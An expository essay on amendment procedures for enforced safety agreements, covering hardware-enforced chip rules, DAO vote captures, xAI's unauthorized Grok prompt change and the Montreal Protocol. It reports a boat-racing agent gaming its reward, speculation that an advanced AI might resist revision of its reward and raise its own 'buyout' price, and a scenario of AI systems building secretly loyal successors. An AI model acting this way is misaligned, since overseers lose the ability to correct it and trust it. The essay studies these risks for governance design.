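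Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of which outcomes are attainable and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The one-round penalty calculation doesn't depend on that proof. A more serious limitation for the grid is that Farrell and Maskin's games have only two players. With three parties and majority rule, the operator and the regulator could excuse a violation even if that harmed the hospitals.

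### Designing the renegotiation in advance

The parties can try to prevent hold-up by deciding in the first contract how they will renegotiate it. *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows that this can typically produce efficient investment, even when a court cannot verify the relevant facts. The contract must give one party all the bargaining power and set the outcome that applies if talks fail.

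If the hospitals have that power in the first example, they can offer the operator barely more than it would get without a deal. They keep nearly all of the 10, so they are willing to spend 6. The operator can expect only the default outcome, so the parties must choose a default that rewards any investment the operator ought to make. In the second example, the hospitals and the regulator would hold the power, offer the operator slightly more than 1, and keep nearly 19.

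Aghion and colleagues obtain these conditions from fairly ordinary clauses. A *specific-performance* clause obliges the parties to carry out the original terms if they can't agree on new ones. A penalty for delay weakens the side that has to pay it. A refundable deposit also weakens the side that pays it if that side earns no interest on the money while talks continue. Software could hold such a deposit and apply the default without anyone's cooperation.

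In a safety agreement, it is hard to choose the default that applies until the parties agree on a change. After the flood-plain survey, specific performance would keep a controller running that everyone knew to be unsafe. The default could instead be a backup controller with very large reserves, but this might cost the operator so much each day that the hospitals could delay to win concessions. If a new proof takes months, penalties for delay may also tempt the parties to approve a change before the proof is finished, so the contract should suspend the penalties while the verifier works.

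### Buying out a refusal

The agreement could instead let the others override a party's refusal for a fixed payment, say $3 million. The operator that loses 1 would come out 2 ahead, and the others would keep 17 of their 20. But the parties have to set this price before they know what the amendment will be. If a later amendment is worth 4 to the others and costs the operator 8, they will still pay the 3 and go ahead, for a combined loss of 4. This also works less well for risks to health than for lost revenue, since paying a hospital does not compensate the patients who bear the extra risk.

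### Arbitrators and limited vetoes

An arbitrator could order the amendment and award the operator its actual loss of 1. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting a third party with better information to fill the gap later. The arbitrator could run the checker to confirm that the amended system meets the proposed ceiling. The operator's costs are harder to verify, and the operator has an incentive to exaggerate them.

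The parties could also limit what each veto covers, or replace unanimity with a voting threshold. This prevents a party that would lose 1 from blocking a gain of 20, but it might let the others impose a loss of 30 on one party to gain 20 themselves. It can also bring back the original hold-up problem. If the others can vote to cut the $8 million payment to $5 million after the hospitals have built the tools, the hospitals won't build them.

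It therefore seems sensible to make some clauses harder to change than others. Promised payments for investments already made should be hard to change without the investor's consent. The parties need a quicker way to change technical terms that may turn out to be dangerous, with compensation decided afterwards so that a dispute about money does not delay the repair.

### When the AI system has to be bought out

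Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss a person and an AI system rather than several human parties. They compare a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, to an incomplete contract. In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. They argue that designers should expect such errors and plan to revise the reward function, as contracting parties plan to renegotiate.

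An advanced AI system might resist the revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may effectively have to "buy out" such a system by giving it an incentive to move from its original reward function to a better one. As with human parties, the original terms would affect how large an incentive it needed, and the system might act in advance to increase that amount. Designers could therefore choose the first reward function with later changes in mind. They could also make the system uncertain about the correct reward, so it has a reason to value human corrections. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this part of their work as speculative. Such resistance could make the grid's amendment rule fail even when all three human parties agreed on a change.

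Later work has mostly taken up the general analogy between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates it, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the original paper. Nobody appears to have modelled hold-up among several parties to a formal AI safety specification.

Another of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples suggests such parties would face the problem often. A robot that earns rewards only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired to carry the boxes will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention it, because she knows others would blame her or make her pay for the damage. Law and custom add these implied terms to human contracts, but a program that checks certificates cannot add them to a specification. Human engineers would probably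 have protected the care homes that joined the network later, but the controller would not. The parties have to fill such gaps by amendment, and each amendment is another opportunity for hold-up.

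## Rules enforced by AI chips: a proposed procedure for amendment

Hardware or software that enforces an agreement needs a way to tell an approved amendment from a forged one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) sketches a way to do this in a flexHEG, a proposed security system for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. ARIA commissioned the work, and the original idea was Dalrymple's. No complete flexHEG is known to exist, so the amendment procedure is still only a design.

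### How a chip would enforce a rule

In a flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, the *guarantee processor*. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the chip's work against a set of rules and stop the chip if it breaks them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system erases the secret keys inside and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

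A typical rule would block the training of very large models unless they pass certain safety tests. Rules like this are hard to write, because it is seldom possible to tell from a computation whether it is dangerous. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which is useful to both the system's owner and an attacker. Guaranteed-safe AI would make enforcement easier, because the chip would only have to run the certificate checker and refuse any controller that failed.

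### Approval by k of n parties

The update procedure comes from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It extends the method that protects ordinary consumer devices. A manufacturer signs new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, with a private key. The device stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. A flexHEG would store the public keys of n parties and accept an update only if at least k of them had signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a short piece of pseudocode for this check:

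1. Compute a *hash* of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all.
2. Go through the signatures one by one. Skip any from a signer who is not on the authorised list, and any from a signer already counted.
3. Use the signer's public key to check that the signature belongs to this fingerprint.
4. Accept the update as soon as k signatures have passed. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

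The fingerprint prevents a party from collecting signatures for a harmless update and attaching them to a different one. Skipping repeated signers prevents one party from signing k times.

The pseudocode checks who approved an update but not what the update does. If enough parties sign a ruleset that endangers patients, the chip will load it. For guaranteed-safe AI, the parties would also want to require that the checker accept a certificate for each new specification before it takes effect.

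Petrie and Aarne also suggest tiered thresholds, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. The grid's three parties could let any two of them move the blackout ceiling between 0.5 and 1 in 10,000, and require all three for any other change. A device can easily check that a number lies within a range, but it can't check that a software update is minor. Since the firmware includes the code that counts signatures, an update to that code could change anything. The safest course is to put every change to the firmware or the world model in the top tier, however small it looks.

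### Getting the update onto every chip

A signed update still has to be installed. If the chips only report which rules they follow, the parties can leave installation to each owner, since everyone can see who is out of date. If the chips are supposed to enforce the new rules, an owner who dislikes those rules could avoid them by not installing the update.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is a licence that the chip needs to keep running. Each licence has an end date and names the oldest acceptable version of the firmware. The chip stops if its licence runs out or its firmware is too old. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner can put off an amendment for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but are more of a burden.

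Aarne and Petrie apply this to agreements between states. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, most flexHEG chips enforce a common set of rules that no state can change alone. A state could still leave by manufacturing chips without the mechanism, but only gradually, which would give the others time to react. In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, the *approvers*, must all sign each update. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months. If the approvers can't all agree on the next one, a majority can extend the current one.

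Without extensions, a failed negotiation would lock every chip, so each approver could demand concessions in exchange for its signature, a severe form of hold-up. But an extension must require more than one signature. Otherwise, after all the approvers agreed on stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

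Requiring a majority of approvers to sign makes it harder to issue two conflicting versions. The chips could also prove remotely which version they are running, though an owner could claim that some had been lost in transit and could not report. Each approver could also keep their signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that they can't issue conflicting versions.

### Vetoes and safeguards against abuse

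If every approver must sign, each has a veto, which makes it hard for one group of states to use the chips for its own political ends. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a new restriction then can't take effect until the most risk-tolerant approver agrees. Adding approvers slows agreement and tends to raise the level of risk the system accepts. The veto also lets the most cautious approver block any loosening, so the existing rules are hard to change in either direction.

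States could vote instead. If an update needs k of n votes, a state must hold more than n − k votes to block it alone. If a state has fewer, the others could pass a rule that slows down only the type of chip that state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

The paper also discusses a more drastic *mutual veto*, in which each bloc can disable much of the other blocs' AI computing by withholding licences. According to the paper, states probably wouldn't use the veto regularly, but it would give those that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

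A company or state that doesn't want to submit to outside rules indefinitely could make a *time-limited binding commitment* by setting its own chips so that they can't be used to break certain safety rules for a fixed period. This reassures others about the near future, but only about those chips, because an owner willing to break the rules openly could move the work to chips without the mechanism.

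Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards against abuse. The rules should deal only with serious threats to international security and should not be enforced on personal devices. If chips need an operating licence, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that nobody could be shut out unless all of those states agreed.

They also suggest a *baseline ruleset* that nobody can revoke. It would always permit small-scale computing, and perhaps any workload the authorities had once approved. A chip whose update had lapsed would fall back on the baseline instead of stopping. For the grid, the equivalent is a certified backup controller. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could patch a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the users' cooperation. If the flood-plain survey showed that the backup controller was also unsafe, the parties could not simply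 withdraw it.

Another safeguard is a *ratchet* that only lets rules become more permissive. It would protect users from oppressive new rules, but the hospitals could never get a tighter specification after bad news. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could make sense if the first rules were very strict, for instance after a major accident.

None of this helps much if a state bypasses the enforcement on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any change and leave every other state bound by rules it could ignore. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements in which chips only report on their use would probably be more stable, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected a violation.

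They illustrate this with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both, is worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the first state to break the agreement wins with probability q, neither state gains by breaking it as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

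With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds if q is below about 0.74. Enforced rules could raise q above this, because the other state would need time to free its own chips. The result depends heavily on W, and Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting than it is in the model.

### Updates every ten minutes

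Dalrymple would like amendments to be much faster than the three-month cycle that Petrie and colleagues give as an example. In a talk, *flexHEG* (2025), he suggested that the rules should be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could use the chips to respond to an AI emergency.

Ten minutes may be enough to broadcast a signed update, but several organisations could hardly agree on one in that time. The hospitals would have to consult their clinicians, the regulator would have to consult its lawyers, and the verifier might need weeks or months to find a new proof. Many amendments aren't that urgent. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the computing power used to train leading models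 has doubled about every six months, and that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. A review every few months would suit a limit that goes out of date at that rate.

To use a ten-minute channel, the parties would have to deliberate beforehand. For the grid, they could agree on an emergency specification with larger reserves, obtain a certificate for it, and settle who may switch to it and when. In a storm, they would only have to make the switch. Even so, enough parties to approve the switch would need someone on duty day and night with access to a signing key. They could let software sign for them, but then anyone who controlled the software or the data it relied on could approve amendments.

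A fast channel would also deliver a hostile update to every chip before most people had read it. It seems sensible to reserve such a channel for emergency measures the parties have already checked, and to delay all other updates.

### Who may amend the amendment rule

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a more general scheme in *Provably safe systems*. Their *provable contracts* use secure hardware to check that an action meets a formal specification before a device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesis machine, can carry it out. A *provable meta-contract* restricts how people may create or modify other provable contracts. It might define a voting procedure for updates, or require every contract to obey local laws. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a top-level meta-contract might encode basic human values.

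The k-of-n procedure is in effect a meta-contract that specifies a vote. A meta-contract can also restrict the content of an amendment, such as by ruling out any blackout ceiling above 5 in 10,000, no matter who signs. Dalrymple wants flexHEGs to have a similar feature, so that an update could permanently rule out certain future rules. A numerical limit is easy to state, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise test for whether a future ruleset unfairly disadvantages a particular state.

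Meta-contracts also lead to a regress. If a meta-contract governs changes to a contract, something else has to govern changes to the meta-contract, and so on. The parties could stop the regress by making the top rule permanent, but they could not then correct it, and an attempt to encode basic human values would almost certainly need correcting.

The other way to stop it is to let the top rule govern its own amendment, as the flexHEG design does. An update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures those updates need. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". It would allow an agreement to start with one state or a few and add others later without new hardware.

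The parties can use a weak amendment rule to remove a strong protection. Suppose that raising the grid's blackout ceiling requires all five signatories, but changing the amendment rule requires only four. Four of them can abolish the unanimity requirement and then raise the ceiling over the objection of the fifth, the hospitals. The threshold for changing the amendment rule therefore has to be at least as high as the highest threshold it protects. But if that threshold is unanimity and one signatory loses its key, the others can't change the rule to give that signatory a new key. Spare keys would solve this, but each spare could also be stolen.

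In practice the regress ends with people who have power outside the system. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the approvers' public keys are installed in the guarantee processor during assembly, so whoever controls assembly chooses the first approvers. The agreement also depends on which chips must carry the mechanism. States would have to keep renegotiating that in the ordinary way, because a flexHEG can't stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without one. Likewise, only the law and the other parties' vigilance would stop the grid operator from replacing the whole controller with an unrestricted one.

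### Choosing a threshold for five signatories

A low threshold makes it easier for an attacker to force through a hostile update, and a high one makes a necessary update more likely to fail. Suppose the grid's three parties add an insurer and a national safety institute, making five signatories. Assume that an attacker controls each key with probability 5 per cent, that each signatory is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

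With a threshold of 3 of 5, a hostile update needs at least three compromised keys. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11 per cent, and the chance of four or five brings the total to 0.12 per cent. A necessary update fails if at least three signatories are unavailable. The same method gives the other figures:

| Signatures required | Hostile update passes | Necessary update fails |
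|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes a hostile update almost 40 times less likely, but it makes a needed update almost 10 times more likely to fail. Even with three signatures, such failures are far more common than hostile updates. If the parties face one attempted attack for every update they need, the fourth signature is worth requiring only if a hostile update would do more than about 65 times as much harm as the failure of a needed one.

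A hostile update could well do that much harm, because it can replace the list of authorised signers and so become permanent, whereas if a signatory is merely away, the others can try again the next day. But a signatory that refuses to sign will probably still refuse the next day. The 10 per cent covers only absence, and disagreement may be the more common cause of deadlock.

Independence is as doubtful an assumption here as it was for the two power lines. The signatories might buy the devices that store their keys from the same supplier. The numbered signing device that Aarne and Petrie suggest would itself be a flexHEG, so a single design flaw could expose the chips and all the signing keys together. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, and each key's overall risk is still 5 per cent, a hostile update passes in about 1.06 per cent of cases when three of the five signatures are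 required and 1.00 per cent when four are required, so the fourth signature adds almost no protection.

People can also act together. Aarne and Petrie expect a state with several representatives to make them vote as a bloc, in which case five keys could amount to one. Attackers have taken over some blockchain projects by acquiring enough votes, without breaking any cryptography. Absences tend to coincide too, since a storm that makes an amendment urgent may also cut off several signatories. The parties would probably gain more from using different suppliers, staff and locations than from adding a signature.

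### How far the hardware is from existing

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the readiness of the components between 2 and 6 out of 9. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. Yet they estimated that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work, with 1 to 4 years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but the owner could remove them more easily.

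In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. Nobody had published a figure for how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and need not make it impossible. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for chips that only report on their use. To guarantee future behaviour, however, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the rules, so enforcing an amendment requires this more difficult kind of protection.

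Existing products offer only part of this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Google and Amazon both sell computing inside secure enclaves, protected areas that can prove which code they are running, but neither offers this protection through its main service for running AI models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that aims to avoid the need for a processor that all sides trust. The method produces evidence of how a group of chips has been used, but others must decide which uses to allow.

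The grid's parties could manage with much less, because they have only one controller to protect and the operator is a licensed company that the regulator can inspect, not a hostile state. Ordinary software can count signatures, so they could adopt k-of-n approval now and rely on inspections and the law to deter tampering.

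## Blockchain votes and the Grok prompt: how the power to amend is captured

In *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), software already counts votes and carries out the result. DAOs manage money and financial services on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers running the same software. A blockchain can store programs as well as payments, and a DAO's rules are stored as programs that run automatically. Members hold tokens, usually with one vote per token, and can vote to change the programs or spend the DAO's money.

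DAOs hold billions of dollars and change their rules regularly, so attackers have had both motive and opportunity to target the *amendment channel*, meaning the people, keys, votes and software through which a change reaches the running system. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) examines 28 attacks and other incidents. Fourteen involved gaining control of enough tokens, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they used, nine exploited flaws in code, and four involved bribery. Some incidents fell into more than one group. Professional security audits looked almost entirely for flaws in code. In many of the incidents that didn't involve such flaws, the vote-counting software worked as intended, so proving it correct would not have helped.

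### Borrowed votes and bought votes

Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a steady price. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same blockchain transaction. The loan gave the attacker a two-thirds majority of the vote, enough to use an emergency procedure that put proposals into effect at once. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine but used it to take Beanstalk's assets. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

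Token voting assumes that voters will suffer from a bad decision, but the Beanstalk attacker had no stake left by the time anyone could react. The emergency procedure made this possible because it accepted any proposal with enough votes, including ones that members had not checked in advance.

The usual defence is delay. If voting opens some time after a proposal appears, a flash loan is useless, because the borrower has to repay it before the vote. A second delay, between approval and execution, lets members who dislike a decision take their money out. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, compared 48 DAOs that had large treasuries in 2024. Nine of those that voted on the blockchain had no delay before execution, and the rest waited between one and three days. Delays also hold up urgent repairs. On the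 grid, the second delay would protect a hospital less than it protects an investor, because a hospital can't leave the power network in three days. It would need the right to challenge the change in that time.

Delays of a few days don't stop someone prepared to buy votes over several months. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by the pseudonymous investor Humpy, asked the lending service Compound to put 499,000 of its own tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had created. An earlier version had failed that month by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The new version passed by 682,191 to 633,636.

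Pahari and colleagues found that the group held over 680,000 tokens, nearly as many as the entire yes vote. It had bought most of them on exchanges in the previous four months and borrowed 118,089 through Compound itself. The borrowed tokens alone exceeded the winning margin of 48,555. About 82 per cent of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, leaving opponents little time to respond. Pahari and colleagues also blame complacency after the earlier failures, even though opponents cast about 55,000 more votes than they had against the previous version.

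At that day's price, 680,000 tokens were worth about $33 million, more than the sum at stake. But the group could return the tokens it had borrowed and resell those it had bought. Compound's token fell by nearly 7 per cent in the day after the vote, and a fall of that size would have cost the group about $2 million on the bought tokens. The cost of capturing a vote is therefore closer to the loss on resale than to the price of the tokens.

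People disagree about whether this was an attack. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) quotes Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, who thought it could be one if the group persisted against the will of all other delegates. Humpy replied that the arrangement allowed only a limited set of actions and ruled out theft. Wintermute, another participant in Compound's votes, objected that only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal, so Compound couldn't recall the money by itself. The two sides reached a truce within two days, and Tally lists the proposal as cancelled.

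Compound's rules defined a valid vote but not the proper ways to acquire voting power. The grid's signatories can't sell their votes on an exchange, but somebody could buy the insurer or take over the company that runs the hospitals. The parties could agree to suspend a signatory's vote when its ownership changes, until the others confirm the new owner.

DAOs can also use simple rules to defend against last-minute voting. Lido, another DAO, accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day, and three others extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required number of votes late. Pahari and colleagues think such rules would probably have defeated the Compound proposal.

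### When few people vote

A majority is easier to buy when most members don't vote. Feichtinger and colleagues studied 26 DAOs in March 2024 and found that, on average, only 5 per cent of all tokens were used in each organisation's last five votes. At that turnout, someone with slightly more than 5 per cent of the tokens could outvote everyone who normally takes part. Voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and a member with few tokens has little chance of affecting the result.

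Many DAOs let members delegate their votes to a representative, which tends to concentrate power further. In three of the 26 DAOs, a single delegate controlled most of the delegated votes. At Compound, twelve delegates were enough for a majority. In six DAOs, at least one holder had more tokens than all the delegated votes combined, and could have taken control by becoming active. Only 57 addresses voted on the disputed Compound proposal, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

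A DAO called Synthetify had been inactive for months when somebody submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the same person passed a proposal that took the organisation's funds. The grid agreement has only a few signatories, and they would presumably all vote, but they could stop reading what they vote on, as a hospital official might after approving twenty routine software updates.

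The standard remedy is a *quorum*, a minimum number of votes that a proposal needs. Setting it too high blocks useful changes. According to figures on Goverland, a site for DAO voters, about 8 per cent of Compound's proposals failed to reach the quorum in the year before September 2024, so the people managing its financial risks had to run votes again. A quorum also does not stop a determined buyer, since the Golden Boys had 680,000 votes and Compound's quorum was only 400,000.

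Compound then delegated 250,000 tokens to eight active participants, and average turnout rose from 508,000 to 713,000 tokens. Every proposal since then has reached the quorum, at least in the months those figures cover. But turnout rose by less than the 250,000 tokens delegated, so the whole increase may have come from those eight people voting. Compound made its quorum easier to reach partly by giving a few people more voting power.

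### A proposal that did something else

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, lost control of its voting system in May 2023 because its members approved a change they misunderstood. The proposal closely resembled one they had already accepted, but it also let its author delete the approved program and substitute another.

The substitute gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*. The attacker took 483,000 tokens, exchanged most of them for about $890,000 in another currency, and then proposed to return control to the members. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to zero. The members regained control largely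 because the attacker let them, since 1.2 million votes were enough to block any attempt to take it back by vote.

Honest mistakes can also mislead voters. For almost four months in 2021, a fault in Tally, a website many DAO members use to vote, turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. The screen showed voters the choice they had made, but few could read the transaction they were signing.

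The defence is to review the code that will run and to make sure nobody can replace it after the vote. A flexHEG chip would check a fingerprint of the approved update. That fingerprint has to cover everything the controller may run, because otherwise the update could later load other code that has no fingerprint on record.

Guaranteed-safe AI offers some extra protection, because a verifier would examine the new controller itself rather than its author's description. If somebody described a change as an efficiency improvement but it raised the risk of a blackout above the ceiling, the proof would fail. But an update whose controller met the ceiling could also add a new signatory, so the parties would need a separate check that the update doesn't change the list of signatories or the vote-counting code. Each party would also need somebody who could understand the results, which is a bigger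 burden for a group of hospitals than for a grid operator.

### Emergency vetoes

Many DAOs let a small committee cancel a proposal after it has passed. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in all five, trusted people could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one successful attack, on Yuan Finance, a veto was also possible, but nobody used it. Ten cases are too few to measure how much a veto helps, but they suggest that it can work if somebody is watching. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had no such oversight.

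Without a veto, members may have to threaten to destroy what they are trying to protect. In November 2023 an attacker acquired enough votes to seize the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project. Its members had already proposed locking the funds away permanently, and that vote would have taken effect first. Neither side wanted the funds locked, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The grid's parties could hardly threaten the hospitals' power supply in the same way.

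A veto committee can itself be captured. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, proposed one for ENS, an organisation whose growing treasury had made it a profitable target. Any four of the committee's eight members could cancel a proposal but not make one. An attacker who gained control of the committee could cancel every proposal, including any to abolish it. The plan therefore let anyone remove the committee's power after two years. It also relied on members with known identities who lived in countries with solid legal systems, so that the courts could serve as a last resort.

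Compound created a similar veto after the Golden Boys' vote, and its members must renew it periodically. It was due to expire in September 2026, but in February 2026 the Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) proposed extending it to February 2030, and the extension has taken effect. The foundation argued that a longer term would make protection more predictable. With a longer term, members will also have fewer occasions to reconsider whether they want the committee.

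Cancelling a proposal is usually safe for a DAO, because its existing rules still work. On the grid, however, a veto could block a repair like the one that followed the flood-plain survey. The parties could limit the veto to changes that raise the risk to patients, or require the committee to switch to a safer certified controller whenever it blocks a repair.

### Changing the software underneath

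The people who run the computers can also change the rules without using the amendment procedure. This happened after a theft from an early investment fund called The DAO, which ran on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in the fund's code to repeatedly withdraw currency, taking about $50 million worth.

Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a changed version of the blockchain that undid the theft. This is called a *hard fork*, because people who reject the change can continue with the old version. Some did, and their blockchain still operates as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

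In this case people used their power over the underlying system to reverse a theft, but a majority could use the same power to take something from a minority. No quorum or veto inside the fund could have prevented that, because the fund's rules ran on software that others controlled. Dissenters were protected because they could keep the old version, but this split the community. The hospitals don't have that option because they can't run a second power network under the old specification.

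### An unauthorised change to Grok

Changing an AI chatbot can be much simpler than this. Its developer gives it a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that it receives with each user's question. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, so whatever controls it had after the first incident did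 not prevent the second.

The company said it would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change, tighten its internal review so that employees could not alter the prompt alone, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. The DAOs' defences are similar in that outsiders can read the actual text, a change needs a second person's approval, and somebody is on duty to intervene.

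The measures are sensible for the problem xAI described, but they leave several gaps. A reader of the published prompt can't easily tell whether Grok is running that version. The prompt also doesn't show tendencies that Grok acquired in training. This change was easy to notice because it affected answers on unrelated subjects, but users might not have noticed if someone had made Grok slightly kinder to one election candidate. Perhaps the largest gap is that the measures restrict employees but not the company's leaders, who can authorise whatever change they like. Users had no vote on the prompt before the incident, and the new measures only let them comment.

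### Instructions as a source of political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize a country by controlling the instructions of AI systems much more powerful than today's. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, this check would disappear. The seemingly technical decision about whom an AI system should obey would then determine who held power.

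They describe a head of state who presses for military robots to follow his orders. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out illegal orders. The leader gets what he wants through ordinary arguments about a specification, without anyone having to break into anything.

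In a second scenario, the head of an AI company tells the AI systems that do its research to build a successor that is secretly loyal to him. That successor builds the next one in the same way, until governments and armies are using systems with a loyalty that no other human knows about. Davidson and colleagues add that people who seized power this way might be able to keep it indefinitely.

Many of their proposed safeguards concern the amendment channel. They recommend that one team write the rules for a model's behaviour, another turn them into training data, and a third train the model. Several people should review all the code, and the company should store a fingerprint of the finished model in several places to detect tampering. The models should refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Outside auditors should see the training data as well as the model. In an experiment Davidson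 and colleagues cite, teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only use the model did not.

One objection is that the argument depends on AI systems that exceed the best human experts at skills such as military planning and hacking. The first two scenarios also require institutions to give them real authority. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and wrote in April 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expect it to become easier as AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will see how companies build new models.

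It is also hard to write rules that prevent coups without making AI systems less useful. In a constitutional crisis, for example, two authorities may each claim the law is on their side, and Davidson and colleagues don't claim to know what an AI system should do then. Spreading control more widely has its own dangers, because if more organisations have access to a model that can design weapons, more people can misuse it.

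The most serious difficulty is that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues reply that neither side can change some safeguards, such as contract terms between a company and a government, without the other's consent. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would help. This is plausible, but the record of the DAOs offers only limited support for it, because their vetoes mostly stopped outsiders who had bought tokens, while Davidson and colleagues worry chiefly about people already in charge. A closer comparison is a captured ENS committee, whose members could use the veto to keep themselves in office.

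## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits when new hazards are found

Delays, quorums and vetoes make an agreement harder to capture, but they also slow its response to a newly discovered danger. Governments have repeatedly faced this problem under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They began with modest limits on eight chemicals, then tightened the limits and lengthened the list as scientists learned more. In 2009, the Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, became the first treaties in United Nations history to include every country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

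### Adjustments and amendments

An *adjustment* changes the limit on a chemical that the Protocol already covers. Under the current *Article 2*, as the Ozone Secretariat publishes it, governments must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, without any parliament having to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

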